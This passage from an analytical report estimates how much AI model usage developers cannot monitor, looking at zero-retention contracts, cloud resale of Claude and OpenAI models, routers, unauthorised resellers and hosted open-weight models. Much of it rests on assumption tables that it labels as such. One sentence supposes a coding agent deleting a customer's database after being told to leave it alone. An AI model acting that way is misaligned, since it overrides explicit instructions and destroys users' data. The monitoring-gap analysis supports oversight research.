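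OpenAI is also testing private inference, which Metz says hides prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its models process them. If OpenAI's classifiers ran inside the protected area, this usage could stay at level B or C. If nothing checked the content, the usage would fall to level A and count toward the strict unseen share, even though it ran on OpenAI's own service.

### What Fable's sales can tell us

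If many customers insisted on ZDR, sales of Fable 5 should have suffered, and they did look weak. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's tools more than two months after its release. The figure comes from the payments company Ramp, which has spending data from 70,000 companies. Business customers had previously tended to move to whichever model a developer presented as its best.

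Analysts and investors mainly blamed the price. Companies had been complaining about AI bills before Fable existed. A week before its launch, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported a consultant's story of a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, did name retention as a further obstacle to adoption. (The International Business Times article attributes the retention rule to the Trump administration, but it was Anthropic's own. The administration's part was to force Fable off the market for much of June, which can't have helped sales either.)

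Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, soon overtook Fable in Ramp's data. This fits the price explanation, but Anthropic had also said it would not impose the storage rule on its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A company that switched to Opus could therefore have been saving money or keeping its ZDR contract, and the spending data don't show which.

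Ramp's data would be more informative if it compared companies that had ZDR contracts with those that didn't. If retention was the main obstacle, Fable spending should have jumped among companies with ZDR contracts after Anthropic began granting exemptions in September, and changed little among the rest. The data also covers only Ramp's customers, who may include few of the large banks that objected most strongly. The 11% figure therefore can't be converted into a ZDR share. It suggests, though, that the June rule affected a fairly small part of Anthropic's business traffic, and Fable's high price makes its share of tokens even smaller. For example, if Fable cost twice as much per token as the average of everything else, 11% of spending would be about 6% of tokens.

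### Putting bounds on the share

There is no published figure for the ZDR share, so it has to be estimated from the kinds of customers who could have a contract. Anthropic's share is easier to estimate because most of its revenue comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put enterprise revenue at 80% of Anthropic's total in June. Consumers can't get ZDR, so 80% is an upper limit. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, so at most about $13 billion of it could have come from usage under ZDR.

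The ceiling should be lower if the 80% includes Claude sold through cloud providers, which is a separate channel. If those sales made up a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and all went to businesses, then businesses would account for 55 of the remaining 75 percentage points, or 73% of direct revenue. The calculation below uses 80% for simplicity.

Getting below the ceiling takes assumptions. Take $100 that customers pay Anthropic directly. Businesses pay $80 of it. Some of that goes on products that don't allow ZDR, such as the enterprise chat app, so assume that $64 goes on products that do. Then divide the $64 among three groups of customers:

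- Regulated organisations, such as banks, hospitals and law firms, pay $16, and half of their usage is under ZDR. That gives $8.
- Companies that build products on Claude pay $19.20, and 30% of their usage is under ZDR. That gives $5.76.
- Everyone else pays $28.80, and 5% of their usage is under ZDR. That gives $1.44.

The total is $15.20, so about 15% of direct revenue would come from usage under ZDR. Only the first $80 has a source. The table gives lower and higher values that also seem defensible.

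| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses' share of direct revenue | 80% | 80% | 80% | Analyst's figure for all revenue |
| Part of that spent on products that allow ZDR | 70% | 80% | 90% | Assumed |
| Regulated organisations' share of eligible spending | 15% | 25% | 35% | Assumed |
| Part of their usage under ZDR | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Product builders' share of eligible spending | 20% | 30% | 40% | Assumed |
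| Part of their usage under ZDR | 10% | 30% | 60% | Assumed |
| Everyone else's share of eligible spending | 65% | 45% | 25% | Derived |
| Part of their usage under ZDR | 2% | 5% | 10% | Assumed |
| **ZDR share of direct revenue** | **4%** | **15%** | **39%** | Derived |

The range is wide partly because one column combines all the low values and another combines all the high values, and either combination is unlikely. Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which matter most. Raising the ZDR share of regulated organisations' usage from 30% to 80% increases the result from 12% to 20%. Raising the ZDR share of product builders' usage from 10% to 60% increases it from 11% to 21%.

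Product builders matter this much because one contract can cover many people. The data company Snowflake told Anthropic that it promises confidentiality to all its customers. If it has ZDR for a Claude feature, that feature is at level B for all of them, including a retailer that would never have asked for ZDR itself. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that some products can pass on ZDR for Fable to their own eligible business customers. Coding tools probably matter most, since agents use so many tokens. Cognition and Factory, which make coding agents, both endorsed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and stressed the privacy of their customers' work.

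These are shares of revenue, and the share of tokens could be higher or lower. People on flat-fee consumer plans can use far more tokens per dollar than API customers, which would make the ZDR share of tokens smaller. But companies that stayed with older, cheaper models to keep their ZDR contracts got more tokens per dollar, which would make it larger.

The same method gives a much lower figure for OpenAI, because most of its usage is ChatGPT. If OpenAI handles about 100 trillion tokens a day, of which 22 trillion go through its API, ZDR can cover at most 22% of its tokens. Applying the table's assumptions to API tokens instead of business revenue gives between 1% and 11% of all OpenAI's tokens, with a middle value of 4%.

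OpenAI's rules on where it stores data could raise that figure. A customer that wants its data kept in Europe, Japan, India or any of six other places outside the United States must first get approval for ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or, in Europe, one of the two substitutes for ZDR. A French insurer that cares only about keeping its data in Europe may therefore end up at level B without objecting to monitoring. If many foreign customers do this, 5% is too low for "everyone else" at OpenAI. Raising it to 20% would increase OpenAI's middle value from 4% to about 5%.

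All these figures count ZDR usage as level B. This was fair in late 2026, when the new monitoring systems were only starting to reach customers. If a third of Anthropic's ZDR usage moved to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the middle estimate for level B would fall from 15% to 10% of direct revenue, and the other 5% would move to level C.

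## Estimating the share sold through clouds and other resellers

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer's classifiers still run. But when a customer buys the same model through another company's cloud, the developer may have no software handling the requests, because the cloud runs its own copy. This usage counts toward both the strict and broad unseen shares. It is probably Anthropic's largest unseen channel, since nearly half of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

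### A request to Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Suppose an insurer uses Claude on Bedrock to summarise claims. Its software sends each claim to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to AWS's *Data protection*, when a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it and the software that runs it into an account that belongs to the Bedrock team. The team has one such account per developer in each AWS region, and the developer has no access to it. Anthropic therefore can't read the insurer's prompts, Claude's answers or Bedrock's logs.

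AWS also does the abuse detection. According to the October 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use automated tools to look for violations of its own rules or the developer's. For most Claude models it stores no text, but it may keep and review images that look like child sexual abuse material.

AWS has separate data-retention rules for the strongest models. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. AWS doesn't share the retained text with either developer.

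This changes how Anthropic's June 2026 storage rule affects the estimate. A company that buys Fable directly from Anthropic and accepts ordinary storage is at level D. If it buys Fable on Bedrock, only AWS staff may read its flagged text, so the same usage is at level A for Anthropic. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, noted on 2 September that AWS had removed a reference to an agreement governing data transfers to Anthropic, so some Fable traffic could have reached Anthropic before the removal.

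Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for monitoring data that the customer holds, have zero retention on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their Fable traffic for 30 days, and customer-held storage is planned. If Anthropic gets its usual alerts under that system, these customers will move from level A to level C.

Level A is less certain for the rest. In June, AWS said it might share "classifier metrics" with developers, meaning scores and patterns without the text behind them, though the October version doesn't mention this. The software that AWS copies may also include classifiers that Anthropic wrote. If Anthropic wrote the classifiers and learned their results, ordinary Bedrock traffic would be closer to level B. Level A still fits better because Anthropic doesn't run the classifiers and couldn't investigate a particular request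 from a summary of scores. The choice affects only the strict share.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud sells Claude much as Amazon does. Google runs the model on its own servers and checks for abuse itself, so this usage is at level A for Anthropic. Gemini usage on the same cloud is at level B because Google trained the model, so Google's classifiers count as developer monitoring. Similarly, AWS's checks on Bedrock count as developer monitoring for Amazon's own Nova models but not for Claude.

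Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and Claude under different arrangements. It runs OpenAI's models itself, with its own filters. It may store suspicious prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them unless Microsoft has approved the customer for an exemption. OpenAI doesn't receive the text, so this traffic is level A. When Microsoft began selling Claude in November 2025, Anthropic's servers handled the requests under Anthropic's data terms, and Microsoft mainly handled billing. Anthropic could monitor that traffic much as it monitors its own API.

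For years, Microsoft was the only large cloud provider selling OpenAI's closed models, but Amazon now sells them too. Both also sell open-weight models, which need a separate estimate.

| Model and seller | Who runs the model | Who checks for abuse | What the seller keeps | Level for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models, Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's software | No text, with an exception for illegal images | A |
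| Claude Fable, Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's software and staff | All traffic, up to 30 days | A |
| OpenAI's closed models, Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's software | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | A |
| Claude, Google Cloud | Google | Google | Depends on the model | A |
| Gemini, Google Cloud | Google | Google | Suspicious prompts, with exemptions | B |
| OpenAI's closed models, Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's software and staff | Suspicious traffic, up to 30 days | A |
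| Claude, Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic keeps it under its own terms | Usually D |

The rows for Claude on Google Cloud and for both kinds of model at Microsoft are based on terms from 2025. We assume these terms still apply in late 2026, but either company may have changed them or added special rules for newer models.

Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. When an office worker asks Copilot to summarise a meeting, the transcript goes to a model that Microsoft runs. OpenAI doesn't see the transcript, and its revenue may not rise with each request, so an estimate based on OpenAI's sales could miss this usage entirely.

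### What the cloud can see

A cloud provider can monitor requests that the developer can't see. If a thief used the insurer's account to write malware with Fable, AWS could find the requests in its 30 days of stored traffic, ask the insurer to explain them and suspend the account. AWS became better able to monitor use of the strongest models during 2026. According to its page on abuse detection, AWS ruled out both storage and human review in June but allowed both for Fable by October.

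A cloud provider's monitoring is a weaker substitute for the developer's when the model itself is at fault. AWS describes its detection as a search for violations of terms of service. A coding agent that deletes an insurer's database after being told to leave it alone may not have violated any terms, so software built to catch abusive customers could easily miss it. Even if AWS noticed the problem, it couldn't retrain Claude. It would have to describe the problem to Anthropic, probably without the transcript, since AWS doesn't share stored text with developers.

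We can't calculate how much cloud usage nobody checks. AWS says only that it "may" use automated detection, so it hasn't committed to scanning every request. The unchecked portion could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the usage Amazon sells. Its size affects how much harm results from the strict unseen share, but not the share itself.

### Anthropic's revenue through clouds

Anthropic's IPO filings contain the best available figures on cloud resale. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft, gives Amazon and Google's combined share of Anthropic's revenue as 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports the same percentages from the public version, filed in October, and adds 48% for the first half of 2026.

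| Period | Total revenue (reported) | Share through clouds (reported) | Revenue through clouds (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

The $2.16 billion matches the amount Reuters found in the draft, so the two versions agree for 2025.

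The last percentage, 48%, isn't quite comparable with the others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* attributes it to all three clouds, but Anthropic signed its deal with Microsoft only in November 2025, so Microsoft can hardly have affected the 2025 figure. If Microsoft brought in 3% of revenue in early 2026, Amazon and Google's combined share would have fallen from 47% to 45%. The clouds' share had probably stopped growing quickly by then, even though they sold more than three times as much in six months as in all of 2025.

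According to Business Standard, Anthropic contracts directly with these customers, although the clouds collect the money. Anthropic may therefore know that the insurer is a customer and roughly how much it spends on Claude, without being able to read any of the insurer's requests.

### Why gross accounting matters

These percentages depend on how Anthropic records a cloud sale. When a customer spends $1 on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon collects the dollar, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic uses gross accounting, recording the whole dollar as revenue and the fee as a cost. Under net accounting, it would record only what it received. Reuters calculated that the cloud providers kept about $351 million of their 2025 Claude sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

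Anthropic defends gross accounting by arguing that it is the "principal" in the sale, since it sets the prices and delivers the service. This argument has no bearing on monitoring, because Anthropic can't see any requests on Bedrock even though it counts as delivering the service there for accounting purposes.

Gross revenue is a better stand-in for usage than net revenue, because the number of tokens depends on what the customer pays and not on how the two companies divide it. Subtracting fees can even reverse the trend. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If all of that went to the clouds, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, though this is probably too high because the group may include other partners. At that rate, net accounting would show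 the cloud share falling from 43% in 2025 to 38% in early 2026, even though customers were spending a slightly larger share of their money through clouds.

OpenAI's accounts, by contrast, understate the share sold through the cloud. When a customer buys through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider and records only its own cut, which is about 20 cents per dollar according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Suppose customers spend $60 on OpenAI's models directly and $40 through Microsoft. OpenAI would record $60 plus $8, and the cloud would appear to account for 12% of its business instead of 40%.

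OpenAI has told investors that gross accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That is a fair concern when comparing the two companies' sales, but estimating usage requires correcting OpenAI's figures instead.

### From revenue to unseen tokens

Anthropic's 48% is a share of revenue, and some of that revenue comes from usage Anthropic can see. The filing, as quoted by Financial Express, discusses how the clouds promote Anthropic's "models, platform, and applications". For example, a company can buy Claude's enterprise chat app through its Amazon account, and its employees still use the app on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic may also be able to see usage of Claude sold by Microsoft. The filing evidently doesn't separate these sales from those where the cloud runs the model, so any estimate has to assume a split.

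Cloud customers may also get fewer tokens per dollar than Anthropic's other customers. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from pay-per-use customers and $789 million from subscriptions. If all cloud sales were pay-per-use, they made up 57% of pay-per-use revenue. Unpaid bills suggest a similar share, since the clouds were responsible for collecting 60% of what customers owed Anthropic at year-end, and pay-per-use customers probably owed most of it.

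If flat-fee subscriptions delivered three times as many tokens per dollar as other sales, the clouds, which accounted for 47% of revenue in 2025, would have accounted for 35% of tokens. Heavy use of older, cheaper models by cloud customers would raise that share.

Of every $100 of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, customers pay $48 through clouds. If 80% of this is for models that the clouds run, that share is $38.40. If each of those dollars buys three quarters as many tokens as a dollar spent elsewhere, the $38.40 counts as 28.8 units of usage, and the remaining $61.60 counts as 61.6 units. The middle estimate of the clouds' strict unseen usage is therefore 28.8 out of 90.4 units, or 32%.

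| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds' share of Anthropic's revenue | 48% | 48% | 48% | Reported |
| Part of that for models the cloud runs | 60% | 80% | 95% | Assumed |
| Tokens per dollar, relative to all other sales | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Assumed |
| **Share of Anthropic's tokens at level A because of clouds** | **17%** | **32%** | **51%** | Derived |

The number of tokens per dollar affects the result most. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising this number from 0.5 to 1.25 increases the result from 24% to 44%. Raising the fraction that the clouds run from 60% to 95% increases the result from 23% to 39%.

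The filing also lowers the estimate for Anthropic's own ZDR contracts, because that estimate assumed that businesses account for 80% of direct revenue. If all cloud customers are businesses, the businesses that buy directly account for 32 of the remaining 52 percentage points, or 62%. The middle estimate for ZDR then falls from 15% to 12% of direct revenue, which is about 6% of Anthropic's total revenue, compared with 38% for models that the clouds run. Cloud sales therefore probably put several times as much usage beyond Anthropic's monitoring as ZDR contracts do, although its dispute with customers over retention got more attention.

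### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is not known to have published the share of its usage that runs through clouds. Its 2025 accounts leaked, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts revenue for that year at $13.07 billion. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of the cost of that revenue. This percentage doesn't measure Microsoft's importance as a seller, because Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, which ChatGPT needs too.

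Even if OpenAI gets only a small part of its revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models, those sales would represent a lot of usage. If OpenAI's cut made up 5% of its 2025 revenue, or about $650 million, and it received 20 cents per dollar of sales, customers would have spent $3.3 billion through Microsoft. That would be 21% of everything customers spent on OpenAI's models.

Token counts suggest a lower share. Microsoft handled an estimated average of 1.4 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and OpenAI's own API was handling 8.6 trillion a day that October, which would make Microsoft's share of the combined volume 14%. This is probably too low, because a yearly average understates Microsoft's volume in October, although Microsoft's total may also include other developers' models. If the same ratio held in mid-2026, when OpenAI's API handled perhaps 22 trillion of its roughly 100 trillion tokens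 a day, usage through Microsoft would be only 3% or 4% of all usage of OpenAI's models. A range of 2% to 10% seems reasonable, since the upper end allows for Amazon's sales and Microsoft's own products.

There is no comparable series for Google either, but one is less necessary because Google sells Gemini mainly through its own cloud, as ByteDance does with Doubao. For both, an estimate can set resale through other companies' clouds close to zero, but this is an assumption.

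### Products built on a developer's API

Many people use a model without an account with its developer or a cloud provider. For example, a programmer might pay a small company for a coding tool that sends every request to Anthropic's API. Anthropic receives the code and the instructions, so under ordinary terms this usage is at level D and adds nothing to the unseen share. But Anthropic may not know which requests came from the same programmer.

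This makes patterns harder to find. If one person tries 500 versions of a forbidden request through the tool, those requests arrive mixed in with millions from other people, all under the toolmaker's account. Developers' APIs have an optional field for an anonymous code that identifies each end user. If the toolmaker fills it in, Anthropic's software can group the 500 attempts together. If it doesn't, the software has to recognise them by their similarity. Stopping the person is also harder, because Anthropic can't close an account it doesn't manage. It can ask the toolmaker to act or cut off all the tool's users.

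A good deal of Anthropic's usage probably comes through resellers. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. In 2025, two customers accounted for 12% each. Anthropic hasn't named these customers in the figures, but companies that resell Claude inside their own products are more likely to spend this much than companies that use it only internally.

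If the toolmaker buys Claude through Bedrock instead, the programmer's requests are at level A, although the programmer sees no difference. Some products may use both routes and switch between them when one is busy. The weighted sum therefore shouldn't treat products as a separate channel. Their tokens should be counted under whichever service runs the model, on the terms the product's maker has agreed to.

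### Routers

Routing services make it even harder to predict where a request will go. OpenRouter, the best known, gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. In late November 2026, it handled more tokens a day than the last known daily figure for OpenAI's own API.

OpenRouter might send a request for Claude to Anthropic, Amazon or Google. The request is at level D if it goes to Anthropic under ordinary terms, but at level A if it goes to Amazon. The level also depends on OpenRouter's agreements with each host and on the customer's choices, such as allowing only hosts that don't retain prompts. When OpenRouter uses its own account with the developer, the developer sees OpenRouter as the customer, much as it would with a toolmaker.

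To assign this traffic to a channel, we would need OpenRouter's volume for each combination of model and host, because a total for each model doesn't separate the Claude requests that Anthropic handled from those that went to a cloud. Without that breakdown, the simplest assumption is that a closed model's routed requests divide between the developer and the clouds in the same proportions as the rest of its usage. Requests for open-weight models mostly go to independent hosts, so they belong in that channel.

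### Unauthorised resellers

Some people resell access without the developer's permission. A reseller might open many accounts under false names and sell access to people in a country where Claude isn't available. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms. Mint says these customers probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers.

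Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* estimates that Anthropic could have earned between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion from users who broke Claude's access rules from January to September. The violations it lists include unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries such as Russia. Anthropic says it takes time to identify violators, who keep paying until they are blocked. The company tightened its checks in August and September, and many Russian users lost their accounts in October.

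This 5% to 7% does not belong in the unseen share. If the reseller's accounts are with Anthropic, the requests run on Anthropic's servers, and its software can check and store them as usual. But the reseller hides who wrote them. It may mix requests from hundreds of strangers in one account and spread a single stranger's requests over dozens of accounts, which defeats software that looks for patterns within an account.

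The percentage may also understate the amount of usage involved. If resellers split flat-fee subscriptions among many buyers, they have a strong incentive to use each subscription to its limit, so their share of tokens would exceed their share of revenue. Anthropic's estimate is probably least reliable for accounts on Bedrock and Google Cloud, where it can't check prompts for signs that many people are using one account.

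## Estimating the volume of open-weight models run by others

An unauthorised reseller of Claude still has to send its customers' requests to Anthropic or to a cloud that sells Claude. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run the models and sell access to them without sending any requests to DeepSeek. Some use of open-weight models therefore completely escapes their developers' monitoring, but not all of it does, because many of these developers also run their models for customers.

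### Who runs the copy

When a programmer uses DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's own API to fix a bug, the request runs on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek can check and store it, just as OpenAI can with its API traffic, even though the model's weights are public.

The programmer could instead use the same model through Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* lists the model alongside those from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. Fireworks receives the request and can monitor it, but DeepSeek can't, so this usage is at level A. The host may also keep the text for some time. Together AI, another host, told customers in *Security event* (2026) about a leak of prompts they had sent in June and July.

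American developers also can't monitor usage of their open-weight models when others run them. IT-Online's *Tokenomics and how inference providers are cutting AI costs* (2026) describes Sully.ai, a medical note-writing company that replaced a closed model with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, hosted by Baseten. OpenAI can't see any of those notes, although it can monitor ChatGPT.

Finally, the programmer's employer could run V4.1 Flash itself, on its own servers or on chips it rents by the hour. This is also level A for DeepSeek, and no host can monitor it either. If the employer keeps no logs, nobody can look at the request later.

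Many customers train an open-weight model further on their own data, which makes it less clear who counts as the developer. Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud* says models customised this way account for 95% of the tokens Baseten serves. If a company retrains Moonshot's Kimi K3 for its coding tool, the company is arguably now the developer. Much of this usage would then count as seen, because the company can log its own tool's traffic. This estimate treats Moonshot as the developer, because Moonshot did most of the training and would have to fix any fault that came from that training.

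### The OpenRouter study

The best-known figure for open-weight usage comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. The researchers work at OpenRouter and at a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, so they have an interest in presenting its traffic as representative.

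The study used records of several billion requests, which included the time, model, host and number of tokens, but it had no access to prompts or answers. It classed a model as open if its weights were public, then added up input and output tokens for each week. Most of the analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025. Over that year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of tokens and other open-weight models 13.7%, for a total of 26.7%, which is closer to a quarter than a third.

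OpenRouter runs a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts to identify what people use the models for. Based on that sample, role-play, such as interactive fiction and chats with invented characters, accounted for about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming for another 15% to 20%.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower share for the same platform. In data collected from OpenRouter's website, open-weight models stayed below 30% of tokens and had lost share since August 2025. Some of the paper's analyses exclude free requests, which may explain part of the difference. An estimate of one-third is therefore at the high end of what OpenRouter's data support for 2025.

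The share rose sharply in 2026, although the available figures measure slightly different things.

| Period | Measure | Share of OpenRouter tokens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Open-weight models | About 33% | Reported |
| June 2026 | Open-weight models, among identified models | 69% | Reported |
| July 2026 | Everything except closed models from the top four US labs | 77% | Derived |
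| Week to 22 November 2026 | The six Chinese models in the top nine | 53% | Derived |

The June figure comes from Tunguz. The July figure comes from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which estimates that the share of tokens going to the top four US labs' closed models fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23%. The volume of tokens going to those models still grew almost fortyfold, so open-weight models gained share without taking existing traffic from them.

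The November figure comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). If all six models have public weights, the figure is a lower limit on the open-weight share, because it leaves out every model below ninth place. But some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American, so the Chinese share is only a rough guide to the open-weight share.

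### Why OpenRouter's share isn't the market's

OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, disproportionately at young companies. They often switch models, which takes only a change to a line or two of code. The ten leading models in December 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier.

These customers are also sensitive to price. When several hosts offered the same model, a host that cut its price by 10% gained slightly more than 10% in usage. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability, so they probably make up a larger share of usage on the platform than in the market as a whole.

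Large customers tend to buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) notes that OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter in the twelve months it studied, probably because most customers use OpenAI's own API. OpenRouter's data also leave out consumer apps such as ChatGPT, which run almost entirely on closed models.

One bias works in the other direction. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so much of their use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Small models' falling share on OpenRouter may not mean that people are using them less.

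The "one-third" figure describes only OpenRouter, which handles a small part of the whole market. In the week to 24 November 2025, the platform handled 7.18 trillion tokens, or about 1 trillion a day. Google was then processing about 43 trillion a day, OpenAI's API 8.6 trillion and China about 100 trillion. OpenRouter's volume was 0.7% of their combined total, so a third of it was about 0.2%. Adding ChatGPT and Anthropic to the total would make both percentages smaller.

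This doesn't mean that open-weight models had only 0.2% of the market, because people also use them elsewhere. If *q* is OpenRouter's share of all tokens, *r* is the open-weight share on OpenRouter and *x* is the open-weight share everywhere else, then:

open-weight share of the market = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *x*

With *q* at 0.7%, *r* at 33% and *x* at a hypothetical 5%, the result is 5.2%. Doubling *r* to 66% raises it only to 5.4%. The result depends almost entirely on *x*, which OpenRouter can't measure.

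OpenRouter has since grown faster than the market, but estimates of its share differ. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put it at 1% to 2% in February 2026. The investment firm Activant Capital put it at 5% to 10% in August, but also said that Fireworks' 25 trillion tokens a day were about nine times OpenRouter's volume. That implies 2.8 trillion a day for OpenRouter. If this were at least 5% of the market, the worldwide total would be at most 56 trillion, about half of what Google alone reported in May. Activant's percentage is therefore too high, unless it refers only to part of the market.

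The lower estimate is better supported. OpenRouter handled 58 trillion tokens a week in July, or 8.3 trillion a day. That is between 1.1% and 2.6% of the estimated world total for mid-2026. By late November, it was handling 30 trillion a day.

### What hosts report

Hosts' own token counts are better evidence of *x*, because they cover customers who don't use a router. Fireworks, the largest host with a published count, reported in July that its daily volume had grown from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion tokens since its previous funding round (Fireworks AI, 2026). The new volume is almost five times OpenRouter's that month.

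| Host | Period | Trillion tokens a day | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, all models | July 2026 | More than 40 | Reported |
| Fireworks, customised models only | November 2026 | More than 40 | Reported |
| Together AI | September 2025 | 2 | Reported |
| DeepInfra | May 2026 | 0.7 | Derived from a weekly figure |
| Baseten | 2026 | Unknown | Only growth reported |
| Open-weight models on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | 2026 | Unknown | Not published |

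The Together AI figure comes from Tunguz (2025), in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, and the DeepInfra figure from Maheshwari, in *The Inference Market Map*. Fireworks announced its November figure at a company conference. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, expects Fireworks' next update to put its total well above 100 trillion. Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of open-model data, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" and says he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft separate open from closed models in their usage figures.

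Companies publish these numbers partly to attract customers and investors. Observer's *Lin Qiao's Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026) repeats a claim that Fireworks, at more than 30 trillion tokens a day, processes more than OpenAI and Google's Gemini. This could at best be true of API traffic, because Google's APIs were handling about 32 trillion tokens a day in July and all its products together had reached 107 trillion a day in May.

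Fireworks' revenue also suggests that its tokens are unusually cheap. Its annualised revenue was just over $1 billion in July, or about $2.7 million a day. At 40 trillion daily tokens, that is about 7 cents per million. Fireworks lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 30 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and even MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a cheaper model, costs 15 cents per million input tokens.

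Caching probably explains much of the gap. Fireworks charges half price or less for cached input and advertises that customers can get up to 99.6% of their input from the cache. Large discounts and smaller models could also lower the average price. The two companies' volumes are comparable only if Google also counts cached tokens. Otherwise, the Fireworks figure overstates its share of the market, perhaps several-fold.

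OpenRouter's volume overlaps with the hosts', so adding the two would count some usage twice. OpenRouter also sends some requests to the models' own developers, so not all of its open-weight traffic escapes their monitoring. In the week to 22 November, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek could see any of those that ran on its own servers.

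### Evidence from businesses and China

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, runs a service similar to OpenRouter. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, open-weight models rose from 13% of its tokens in April 2026 to 56% in August. This supports the trend on OpenRouter, but Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, are mostly software developers who can switch models easily.

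The same models accounted for only 14% of spending through Vercel, so the average closed-model token cost nearly eight times as much as the average open-weight one. Business surveys that measure spending can therefore understate how much companies use open-weight models. If a survey found that companies spent 10% of their model budgets on open-weight models, and prices were like Vercel's, those models would account for about 46% of the tokens.

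Investors also run or fund some of the best-known business surveys. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys by a16z and by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo estimated that companies' spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Spending surveys miss most self-hosting, so these surveys are a poor basis for estimating a token share even if the investors' interests don't affect the answers.

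No published national count for China separates open from closed models. The closest evidence comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which found that 44% of the 2026 scientific papers relying on a single model family used an open-weight one. Half of those used Alibaba's Qwen. But these are shares of papers, not tokens, and researchers have special reasons to want a model they can inspect and keep unchanged.

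China's token totals limit how much open-weight usage there could go unseen by developers. ByteDance's Doubao models, whose main versions are closed, handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. The higher official estimate of China's total is 500 trillion a day, which leaves up to 320 trillion for other models. Developers must also see much of that remainder, since Alibaba runs Qwen on its own cloud and DeepSeek has its own app and API. The unseen share includes only usage on someone else's servers, such as when a Chinese bank runs DeepSeek's model in its own data centre.

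### Why downloads don't measure use

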